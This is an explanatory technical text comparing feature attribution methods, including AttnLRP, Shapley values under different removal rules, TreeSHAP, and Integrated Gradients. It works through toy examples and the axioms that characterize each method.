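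*AttnLRP*, a method from Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), includes that second part. It splits the relevance of each product equally between the two factors, then sends the attention weights' half back through softmax to the queries and keys. The inputs' relevance still doesn't add up exactly to the output, because softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. Some of the relevance therefore belongs to no input, as with a bias.

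Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested both repairs in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They took about 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and checked whether either of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. For sentences where the model chose correctly, the success rates were:

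| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| LRP with fixed attention | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |

Either repair does much better than plain gradient times input, which did no better than chance on GPT-2. Which repair is better depends on the model, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The test also assumes that a model picks the verb based on the verb's subject, but it might sometimes use another clue.

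*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for AttnLRP. On short film reviews classified by BERT, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.52 for LRP with fixed attention. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26 respectively. However, leave-one-out is a questionable benchmark because it can miss redundant words.

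Their other objection, which doesn't depend on that yardstick, is that splitting products equally makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying 2 and 3 first gives them 6 each and gives 4 a score of 12. Multiplying 3 and 4 first gives 2 a score of 12 and the others 6 each. Integrated Gradients from zero gives each number 8 in either order. You and colleagues also built two small attention networks without softmax that computed the same function by multiplying in different orders, and AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79.

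They suggest treating larger blocks of attention as single units, so that fewer results depend on the grouping. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead defines rules for elementary operations such as multiplication, so that a new architecture built from familiar operations needs no new rules. Another repair accounts for the positional encoding, which gives transformers information about word order. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions ignored this encoding and so lost part of the total.

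Researchers have begun to use these scores while a model is running, as well as to explain it afterwards. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules inside models that combine text with other kinds of input, to reduce false statements in their answers.

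## What it means for a feature to be absent

Shapley values gave each symptom in the sickness score +1, but only because an absent symptom counted as 0. Most models can't run with a feature missing, since a tree needs a value at every split it reaches and a network needs a number for every input. A method that removes features has to replace them with something, and that choice determines the value function v(S). For the same model and patient, a different choice can change the +1 to −0.5.

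### Four ways to fill the gap

In the formulas below, x is the case to explain, S is the set of present features, and A is the set of absent ones.

**A fixed reference** supplies the absent features from one chosen input r:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_A)

People often use all zeros as the reference, but what zero means can depend on how the data are coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. For a man, gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions. Using each feature's average as the reference solves this problem for linear models, but no real patient has the average value of a yes-or-no feature, such as half a fever.

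**Marginal removal** fills in the absent features from randomly chosen cases in the data, whatever the present features are, and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_A)]

**Conditional removal** averages only over cases that share the present features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

If height is absent and the present feature is an age of six, marginal removal may fill in a height of 190 cm, while conditional removal fills in the height of a six-year-old. Many articles call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

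**Retraining** fills in nothing. It fits a separate model f_S to each set of features and uses that model's prediction:

v(S) = f_S(x_S)

This takes 2ᴹ models for M features, so it is practical only when M is small. The idea is much older than SHAP. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces it to work by Kruskal in 1987 and by Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001, which used Shapley values to divide a linear regression's explained variance among its features.

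### How +1 becomes −0.5

Suppose again that the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, so the average score is 3 and patients with a fever average 3.5. The symptoms are then independent, so marginal removal also gives 3.5 when only the fever is present.

| Symptoms present | v with a no-symptom reference | v with marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 3 |
| Fever only | 5 | 3.5 |
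| Cough only | 5 | 3.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each symptom | +1 | −0.5 |

Under marginal removal, fever adds 0.5 when it comes first and subtracts 1.5 when it comes second, for an average of −0.5. Both answers are correct, because the patient scores 2 points more than someone with no symptoms and 1 point less than the average person, and the symptoms share each difference equally. Conditional removal also gives −0.5 here, because knowing about one symptom doesn't help predict the other.

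The marginal answer is also the average of the answers from every possible fixed reference. Fever gets +1 against a person with no symptoms, −3 against a person with only a cough, and 0 against anyone with a fever, because the feature has the same value in both people. The four kinds of person are equally common, so the average is (1 − 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = −0.5.

### A feature and its exact copy

Marginal and conditional removal can give different answers when features are related. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an extreme case in which two features are identical. The model reads only the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and their shared value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The case to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 1.

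| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The only difference is in the row for x₂ alone. Marginal removal fills in x₁ at random, so knowing x₂ doesn't help. Conditional removal uses only cases with x₂ = 1, where x₁ is always 1 too. Whichever feature comes first then gets the full 0.5, and each comes first in half of the orders. Retraining gives the same result as conditional removal, because a new model trained only on x₂ would predict as well as the old one.

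Conditional values therefore depend on which columns the dataset contains, including columns the model doesn't use. With nine copies of x₁ in the data instead of one, x₁'s share would fall from 0.25 to 0.05 without any change to the model.

### The case for being true to the model

Janzing and colleagues consider it wrong to give x₂ any credit. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the program. In the world, x₁ and x₂ always match, but anyone can enter a different x₂ without changing x₁, and the output will stay the same. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causation, do(X = x) means setting a variable to x rather than observing that it equals x. Setting some of the program's inputs while the others vary as usual gives exactly the marginal value function.

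Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations in 2017, but these are hard to compute, so they suggested marginal expectations as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations from the start, and that attempts to "improve" it with better estimates of the conditional ones make it worse.

Their experiments add little to the argument. They compared both kinds of Shapley value with a known correct answer for linear models, each feature's weight times its distance from the mean, and marginal values came much closer. But that formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the test was bound to favor marginal values.

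Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application. Their example for marginal values is a loan applicant who wants to know why a lender's model turned them down. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

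This test has the same weakness, because marginal values for a linear model measure exactly how much the output changes when a feature moves to its average. It does illustrate that changing a feature the model ignores can't help an applicant. But the ranking is not a plan of action, because paying off a debt may change several features at once, and the test changed them one at a time.

### The case for being true to the data

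Marginal removal often runs the model on inputs that could never occur, such as the six-year-old who is 190 cm tall. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2021) calls the underlying assumption that features are uncorrelated "untenable".

In the copied-feature example, x₂ always equals x₁, so the model 11x₁ − 10x₂ makes the same prediction as x₁ on every real case. Both models fit the training data equally well, and a regression with duplicated columns could easily produce something like the first. For the case with both features at 1, this model's marginal Shapley values are +5.5 and −5, though the prediction is only 0.5 above average. These large values come from the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in real cases and for which the model returns 11 and −10. The conditional Shapley values are 0.25 for each feature in both models. Someone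 debugging the model might want to know about the 11 and the −10, but someone who wants to understand its predictions for real people probably wouldn't.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a more formal argument for conditional removal. If a model outputs the probability of an event, the laws of probability determine what that output should be when only some features are known, and the paper proves that only conditional removal gives this value. In the copied-feature example, anyone who knows that x₂ = 1 can be sure that x₁ = 1 and should predict 1, but marginal removal gives 0.5. The proof supports conditional removal when v(S) is meant to be a prediction from partial information, but Janzing and colleagues would say that explaining the program requires something else.

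Chen and colleagues illustrate the use of conditional values with a biologist who wants to find the genes behind a drug response, not to explain a particular model. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones, because a gene the lasso had dropped could still get credit through a correlated gene it had kept.

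But an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, did about as well with marginal values. Fitting and tuning it took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. A biologist may therefore do better to switch to a model like this than to switch to conditional values.

Credit for unused features can be useful or misleading. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health records from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional values still gave BMI some credit because it is correlated with features the model used. In lending, such credit could reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for race, although simpler checks of correlation can do that too. It could also lead an auditor to wrongly accuse a lender of using race directly.

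### Estimating conditional values

Conditional values are also hard to estimate. The obvious method, averaging the model's outputs over the training cases that match the present features, fails with continuous measurements, as *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows. If no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure, age or BMI, any one of these features identifies the patient whose prediction is being explained. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so they all get the same Shapley value, whatever the model does.

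Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on a lasso model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The seven unused features got non-zero attributions, and when they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on the cutoff someone chooses for a near match. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed reference, which always gives unused features zero attribution.

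Later methods learn the conditional values instead of looking them up. Frye and colleagues developed two approaches. One trains a generative model to fill in plausible values for the absent features. The other trains a surrogate F to reproduce the original model's output from incomplete inputs, by minimizing the average of (F(x_S) − f(x))² over many cases and random sets S. The conditional average minimizes expected squared error, so a perfectly trained surrogate would match the conditional value function exactly. In practice, both models make errors, which carry over into the explanation.

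### The two modes of TreeSHAP

Software for TreeSHAP offers two ways to handle absent features. The interventional mode uses marginal removal with a set of background cases. The original, path-dependent mode weights each branch by its share of the training cases when a tree splits on an absent feature.

Covert and colleagues describe the path-dependent mode as a rough approximation of conditional removal, and it can be very rough. Suppose 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% have only a cough. The average score is 1.8, so the patient with both symptoms scores 0.2 above average.

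| Method | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Conditional removal | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree tests fever first | −0.35 | +0.55 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree tests cough first | +0.55 | −0.35 |

The two trees make identical predictions, and the symptoms are interchangeable in both the model and the population, yet the path-dependent mode gives the two symptoms opposite signs. If the tree tests fever first and cough is absent, the algorithm fills in cough from the training counts below the fever split, so the value is conditional on fever. When fever is absent, the algorithm reaches the fever split before it has used the patient's cough, so it fills in fever from the whole population. The result mixes a conditional value for one symptom with a marginal value for the other. Sundararajan and Najmi report that when Lundberg was asked what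 distribution the method assumes, he answered "the distribution generated by the tree".

The table also shows an exception to Sarpong and Commey's statement that marginal and conditional removal give different Shapley values whenever features are dependent. The value functions differ here when only a fever is present (3.5 against 2.6), but the Shapley values are equal because the symptoms are symmetric.

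### Bringing in causes

Conditional removal accounts for associations between features but not for what causes them. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate this with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. To find the value of a degree alone, marginal removal fills in the age and seniority of random employees, which ignores that a degree can lead to a more senior job. Conditional removal fills in the age and seniority of employees with degrees. This includes the degree's effect on seniority, but it also changes the person's age, which a degree does not affect.

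Their value function sets the present features and lets only the consequences follow:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here Y is the outcome to explain, which can be a model's prediction. Parafita and colleagues apply the do-operator to the features in the world, so a change in education can also change seniority. Janzing and colleagues instead apply it to the program's inputs.

An alternative keeps conditional removal but restricts the orders in which features can arrive. Bucur (2025) describes these asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that put causes before their effects. For the copied feature, the answers now depend on which feature causes the other:

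| Method | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Asymmetric | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Causal (do) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

If x₂ causes x₁, asymmetric values give all the credit to x₂ and none to x₁, the only feature the model uses. That may suit someone looking for root causes, but it would mislead someone checking the program.

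Causal values require a diagram of what causes what, which the data alone usually can't provide. Even with the diagram, earlier work needed a separate formula for each set of features, and often separate models to estimate its terms. Parafita and colleagues train one model that simulates the whole causal process. To evaluate a set S, they fix its features in the simulation and simulate the rest. They also found a way to skip many sets, although the exact calculation can still take exponential time. The results depend on the diagram being correct, and the simulation can estimate only the causal quantities that the diagram and data together determine.

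*cc-Shapley* (2026) deals with collider bias, in which two unrelated things appear related once we know about an effect they share. Suppose a blood marker rises after exercise and in people with a disease, and exercise has no effect on the disease. If half of the people have the disease and, independently, half have exercised, then someone with a raised marker has a 2/3 chance of having the disease. Learning that they exercised lowers the chance to 1/2, because exercise already explains the marker. In a model that predicts these probabilities correctly, exercise has a conditional Shapley value of −1/12 for this person.

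The model lowers its estimate for people who exercised, so the −1/12 is a reasonable explanation of the prediction. A scientist could still misread it as evidence that exercise protects against the disease. *cc-Shapley* replaces conditioning on the other features with interventions, and includes a proof that this removes the false association. On real and synthetic data, the change made some associations disappear or switch sign.

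### Removal as a common framework

Filling in absent features is only one of the choices behind an explanation. Covert and colleagues sorted 26 methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarize the results. Their classification includes most methods that alter inputs, but not those that rely on gradients alone.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour explained | Summary |
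|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, for image patches | zeros | one prediction | remove one feature |
| RISE, for images | zeros | one prediction | average output with the feature present |
| LIME, for images | default values, such as grey | one prediction | additive surrogate |
| Kernel SHAP | marginal | one prediction | Shapley values |
| Breiman's shuffling test | marginal | error over the dataset | remove one feature |
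| SAGE | conditional | error over the dataset | Shapley values |

The choices are independent, so it is possible to change one and keep the others. For the patient with both symptoms, two of the removal rules and four of the summaries give eight different numbers for fever:

| Removal | Remove only fever | Add only fever | Average output with fever present | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-symptom reference | −3 | +5 | 3.5 | +1 |
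| Marginal, independent symptoms | −1.5 | +0.5 | 2.75 | −0.5 |

Explaining a different behaviour changes the answer again. Suppose the patient's true score is 2, so the model is exactly right, and we explain its squared error instead of its prediction. With the no-symptom reference, the error is 4 with neither symptom present, 9 with one and 0 with both. Adding fever first increases the error by 5, and adding it second reduces the error by 9, so on average fever reduces the error by 2.

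Lundberg and Lee, the inventors of SHAP, did not settle on one removal rule for every purpose. In the same year, they co-wrote Covert and colleagues' article, which recommends conditional removal with Shapley values, and Chen and colleagues' article, which recommends marginal removal for most explanations of a model.

The framework also shows that some methods don't fully remove a feature. Blurring part of a photograph can leave a large shape, such as a mountain, easy to recognize. LIME's version for tables replaces a removed category with a different one chosen at random. A yes-or-no symptom has only one alternative, so LIME always fills in the opposite of the patient's actual value, and the output still depends on the symptom that was supposed to be removed.

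## Consistency and the other axioms

Even after the removal rule is chosen, there are several ways to turn a model's outputs into one number per feature. With the no-symptom reference, four of them assigned fever the values −3, +5, 3.5 and +1. We can choose among them by listing properties that any good attribution should have, called axioms, and working out which methods have them. Lundberg and Lee argued for SHAP using the axioms of completeness, missingness and consistency.

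### Three axioms

Let N be the set of all features, v(S) the value function and φᵢ the attribution of feature i.

**Completeness**, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, requires the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the reference output:

Σ φᵢ = v(N) − v(∅)

Leave-one-out breaks this axiom. In the earlier example, it gave two features −3 each for a score of 2. If the contributions can add up to any total, a reader can't tell whether −3 is a large or small part of the prediction, or whether the listed features account for all of it.

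**Missingness** concerns parts that the input lacks from the start. If x′ᵢ is 1 when the input contains part i and 0 when it doesn't, then

x′ᵢ = 0 implies φᵢ = 0

A method that broke this axiom could attribute a spam filter's decision to a word that the email doesn't contain. All the methods that Lundberg and Lee reviewed satisfy it. The axiom has no effect in a table where every patient has a value for every feature.

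**Consistency** compares two models, with value functions v and w:

if w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every set S without i, then φᵢ(w) ≥ φᵢ(v)

Under the consistency axiom, if a feature adds at least as much to the second model's output as to the first's, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not be lower in the second. A method that broke this axiom could lower a feature's score because the model relies on it more, so a high score would be poor evidence that a feature matters. Detecting a violation requires more than one explanation, because the axiom compares two models.

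### Two trees that expose an inconsistency

Lundberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that several importance scores in common use for trees break consistency. Their example has two small trees that predict a risk from fever and cough, with the four combinations equally common:

| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 10 |
| yes | yes | 80 | 90 |

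Model B adds 10 to Model A's output for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more in B and fever matters as much as it did in A. Model A's tree tests fever first, but Model B's tests cough first because cough is now the more informative symptom.

**Gain**, which dates back to Breiman and others (1984), scores each feature by the variance its splits remove. Model A's outputs have a variance of 1,200. It splits on fever first, leaving one group with outputs of 0 and 0 (variance 0) and another with 0 and 80 (variance 1,600). The average variance is now 800, so fever's gain is 400. The cough split then removes the remaining 800. Model B's outputs have a variance of 1,425. It splits on cough first, which again leaves an average variance of 800, so cough's gain is only 625 and fever's is 800.

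The **path-based score**, which Lundberg and colleagues attribute to Saabas, explains a single prediction by following the case down the tree and crediting each feature with how much the average output changes after the test on that feature. For a patient with both symptoms, Model A's average goes from 20 to 40 after the fever test and to 80 after the cough test, so cough gets 40. Model B's average goes from 25 to 50 after the cough test and to 90 after the fever test, so cough gets 25.

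For the Shapley values, we can use marginal removal. In Model A, v is 20 with neither symptom present, 40 with either one and 80 with both. Cough adds 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, for an average of 30. In Model B, v is 25 with neither symptom, 45 with fever, 50 with cough and 90 with both. Cough now adds 25 or 45, for an average of 35. Both of its contributions are 5 higher than in Model A, so consistency forbids a lower attribution. (The rise is 5 instead of 10 because half of the people in the comparison group get the extra 10 too.)

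| Score for cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 800 | 625 |
| Number of splits | 2 | 1 |
| Path-based score, patient with both symptoms | 40 | 25 |
| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling cough | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Shapley value, patient with both symptoms | 30 | 35 |
| Average size of the Shapley value, all patients | 20 | 25 |

The number of splits falls because each tree tests its second symptom in both branches. (Tiny differences in the outputs, which the example rounds away, justify the extra split.)

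Gain and the path-based score go wrong here because they depend on the order of the tests. Most of the risk comes from having both symptoms together, and that effect shows up only at the second test, so whichever symptom the tree tests second gets most of the credit. Rebuilding Model A with cough at the top would swap the two symptoms' path-based scores without changing any prediction.

Lundberg and colleagues constructed these trees to show that the scores can mislead. The example doesn't show how often the scores mislead in trained ensembles, where the order of tests varies from tree to tree. The researchers also asked 34 people recruited online to divide Model A's 60-point difference between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split, which is the Shapley answer. This result supports treating the two symptoms alike more than it supports consistency, because the participants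 divided the credit for only one model.

### Why only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms

Lundberg and Lee rely on a theorem that the economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985. It states that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, consistency (which Young called strong monotonicity) and **symmetry**:

if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ

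The Shapley value satisfies all three. In every order, the changes add up to v(N) − v(∅), so their averages do too. Interchangeable features make the same contributions equally often, so their values are equal. The Shapley value is a positively weighted average of a feature's contributions, so it can't fall if none of them falls.

To show that no other rule works, we apply consistency in both directions. If a feature makes exactly the same contributions in two models, its attribution in each must be at least as high as in the other, so the two attributions are equal. This weaker property, called marginality, is all the proof needs from consistency. Young emphasized this point, according to *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023).

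In Model B, cough adds 25 if it comes first and 45 if it comes second. We can invent a value function in which both cough and fever make these contributions. Its value is 0 with neither symptom, 25 with either one alone and 70 with both. By symmetry and completeness, each symptom must get 35. Cough makes the same contributions in Model B, so by consistency it must get 35 there as well. The total to divide in Model B is 90 − 25 = 65, which leaves 30 for fever. These are the Shapley values, and they are the only values that satisfy the axioms.

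With more features, the proof needs a chain of invented value functions. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives an example with three features, in which we want the attribution of feature 2:

| Features present | Original | First invention | Second invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
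| All three | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first invented case leaves all of feature 2's contributions unchanged but makes features 1 and 2 interchangeable. The second keeps feature 3's contributions as they were in the first and makes all three features interchangeable, so each must get 1. Feature 3 must then also get 1 in the first case, which leaves 3 for features 1 and 2 to share equally. Feature 2 therefore gets 1.5 in the first case, and also in the original, because its contributions are the same in both. Similar reasoning gives the values for the other two features.

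The same step works for any number of features. Suppose the features in some group are already interchangeable, and take a feature outside the group. If the other features outside the group are held fixed, its contribution depends only on how many members of the group are present. We can therefore add up its contributions one at a time, as in 25 + 45 = 70 above, to build a value function in which it is interchangeable with the group. Repeating this step eventually makes all the features interchangeable.

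The invented value functions needn't resemble those of any trained model, so the proof assumes a rule that covers every possible value function. Pintér shows that the proof also works within some narrower classes, such as value functions that never decrease when a feature is added.

Shapley's original proof used different axioms, which Sarpong and Commey list as completeness, symmetry, linearity (the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions) and dummy (a feature that never changes the value gets 0). Any value function is a sum of terms that each apply only when a particular set of features is present. For the sickness score, the terms are 5F, 5C and −8FC. By dummy, features outside a term's set get none of that term, and by symmetry and completeness, the features inside it share the term equally. By linearity, each feature's attribution is the sum of its shares,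 which is the shortcut that gave fever +1 earlier.

Young's theorem doesn't assume linearity, an axiom that is natural for an ensemble that sums its trees but harder to justify for other models. It doesn't assume dummy either, because dummy follows from the other axioms. A feature that never changes the value makes the same contributions as it would in a model that always outputs 0. Every feature gets 0 in that model, so the unused feature must also get 0 in the original model.

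### Whether symmetry is redundant

Lundberg and Lee leave symmetry out of their theorem, claiming that it is redundant in their setting. Sarpong and Commey repeated the theorem in that form in 2026. But van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), disproves the redundancy claim with a counterexample.

The counterexample removes features in the same fixed order for every model. Each feature's attribution is the output before its removal minus the output after. If fever is removed first from the sickness score, fever gets 2 − 5 = −3 and cough gets 5 − 0 = 5. These attributions add up to the model's output of 2, and missing features get 0 by definition. The rule is also consistent, because each attribution is one of the feature's contributions and can't fall unless that contribution does. But fever and cough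 get different attributions even though they are interchangeable in this model.

The path-based tree score also uses a single feature order, but that order depends on the tree, which is why the score violates consistency.

Without symmetry, infinitely many rules satisfy the remaining axioms, because any fixed weighted average over orders does. Asymmetric Shapley values are a practical example. They drop symmetry so that causes can come before their effects, and they still satisfy completeness, missingness and consistency.

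Van Batenburg traces the mistake to a step in Lundberg and Lee's supplementary proof that swaps two features, which already assumes symmetry. Van Batenburg also finds that symmetry can conflict with missingness if it covers features that the input lacks. Suppose a value function is 0 with no features, 1 with either of two features and 2 with both, and the input contains only feature 1. Missingness requires feature 2 to get an attribution of 0, so symmetry requires feature 1 to get 0 too, but completeness requires feature 1 to get 1. Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry and consistency to the features that the input contains, and with that change derives the uniqueness of the Shapley value from Young's theorem.

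This correction doesn't change SHAP values, because Shapley values already satisfy symmetry. But the theorem now leads to SHAP only if you also accept symmetry.

Completeness and consistency are not redundant either. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value are both symmetric and consistent but not complete. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's contributions to every set of the other features, weighting each set equally. If a model outputs 1 when all three of its features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature changes the output for only one of the four sets of the other two. Its Banzhaf value is 1/4, so the three values add up to 3/4, whereas the Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to 1. Splitting the total equally among all the features, regardless of the model, is complete and symmetric but not consistent, because even a feature that has no effect on the output gets a share.

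### The axioms for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar argument for Integrated Gradients in 2017. Their axioms concern a function f of continuous features, an input x and a reference x′:

- **Sensitivity (a):** if x and x′ differ in only one feature and f(x) ≠ f(x′), that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients break this axiom when the output saturates.
- **Sensitivity (b):** if f doesn't depend on a feature, that feature gets 0. This is the dummy axiom.
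- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- **Linearity:** φ(αf + βg) = αφ(f) + βφ(g).
- **Completeness:** Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).
- **Symmetry:** if swapping features i and j never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then φᵢ = φⱼ.

They argue for uniqueness in two steps. First, they claim that only path methods satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. A path method adds up the slopes along some route from the reference to the input; Integrated Gradients uses the straight line. Second, they claim that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Later authors found gaps in both steps.

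The claim about path methods relies on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing (he is not the Friedman who developed gradient boosting). The theorem assumes that the total cost never falls when someone demands more, and that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that the theorem doesn't carry over to networks, because a network's output can fall when a feature increases. Friedman's result covers only paths along which each feature moves in one direction, but without the restrictions on costs and shares, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms.

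Suppose the model is 80ab, a smooth version of Model A, and the route raises fever, raises cough, lowers fever, lowers cough, and then raises fever and cough again, in that order. The output changes only when one symptom moves while the other is present, so cough gets +80 for each of its two rises and fever gets −80 for its fall. The totals, 160 for cough and −80 for fever, add up to 80, as completeness requires, but fever has a negative attribution even though raising fever never lowers the output.

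Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with another axiom, **non-decreasing positivity**, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving from the reference towards the input never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are averages over one-way routes. Integrated Gradients is one such method. So are Shapley values with a fixed reference, which average over the routes that switch on one feature at a time.

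They also point out that completeness doesn't imply sensitivity (a) in general, because a method could attribute the whole change in output to a feature that didn't change. Sarpong and Commey still list that implication.

The claim about symmetry failed because the axiom applies only when two features have the same starting value and the same ending value. In 2021, Lerma and Lucas found that a method can satisfy symmetry by taking the straight line in those cases and a different route in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fixed this in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* by adding **affine scale invariance**, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. We can then rescale every feature that differs from its reference so that the reference is 0 and the input is 1. Symmetry now applies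 to every pair of these features, so they must all move together, and the straight line is the only one-way route on which they do.

This result compares only methods that use a single route. Shapley values with a fixed reference also satisfy symmetry and scale invariance, so we need another axiom to distinguish them from Integrated Gradients. One candidate is **proportionality**, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the features' total and the reference is 0. Suppose a lender's model computes risk as the cube of total debt, and an applicant has debts of 2 and 1, so the risk is 27. Integrated Gradients attributes 18 to the larger debt and 9 to the smaller. The Shapley values are 17 and 10, so the larger debt gets less than twice as much as the smaller one.

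Another candidate is **symmetric monotonicity**, a version of consistency for slopes. If the slope for one feature is at least as high as the slope for another everywhere between the reference and the input, its attribution per unit must be at least as high too, whether the features belong to the same model or to different ones. The slopes for the two debts are equal everywhere, so their attributions per unit must be equal. Integrated Gradients gives 9 per unit for both, while Shapley values give 8.5 and 10. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for smooth functions, only Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). Networks with ReLU units need a slightly stronger set of axioms, and the theorem doesn't cover cases where Integrated Gradients is undefined. One such case is a model that outputs the larger of two inputs, when the inputs are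 equal and the reference is (0, 0), because the slopes don't exist anywhere along the line from the reference to the input.

Integrated Gradients, however, breaks consistency as Lundberg and Lee define it. It gave fever +1 for one smooth version of the sickness score and +2⅓ for another, although fever's contributions are the same in both. This is a fault if symptoms can only be present or absent, but not for debts, which can take any value in between. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best, and regard the additional axioms as a guide to where Integrated Gradients is preferable.

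### Methods against axioms

In this table, "symmetric" means that two features get equal attributions if they are interchangeable in both the model and the reference data and have the same value in the input.

| Method | Complete | Unused feature gets 0 | Symmetric | Consistent | Implementation-invariant | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, fixed reference or marginal | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
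| Shapley values, conditional | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | yes | if no split uses it | no | no | no | yes |
| Path-based tree score | yes | if no split uses it | no | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME, fitted to every subset | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
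| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |

Sarpong and Commey published a larger table of this kind, and several of its entries differ from these. They list TreeSHAP as satisfying every axiom here. That is correct for its interventional mode, but its path-dependent mode can assign different contributions for two trees that make identical predictions, as in the example with correlated symptoms. The path-dependent mode is consistent only if we measure contributions with each tree's own value function, which changes with the order of the tests.

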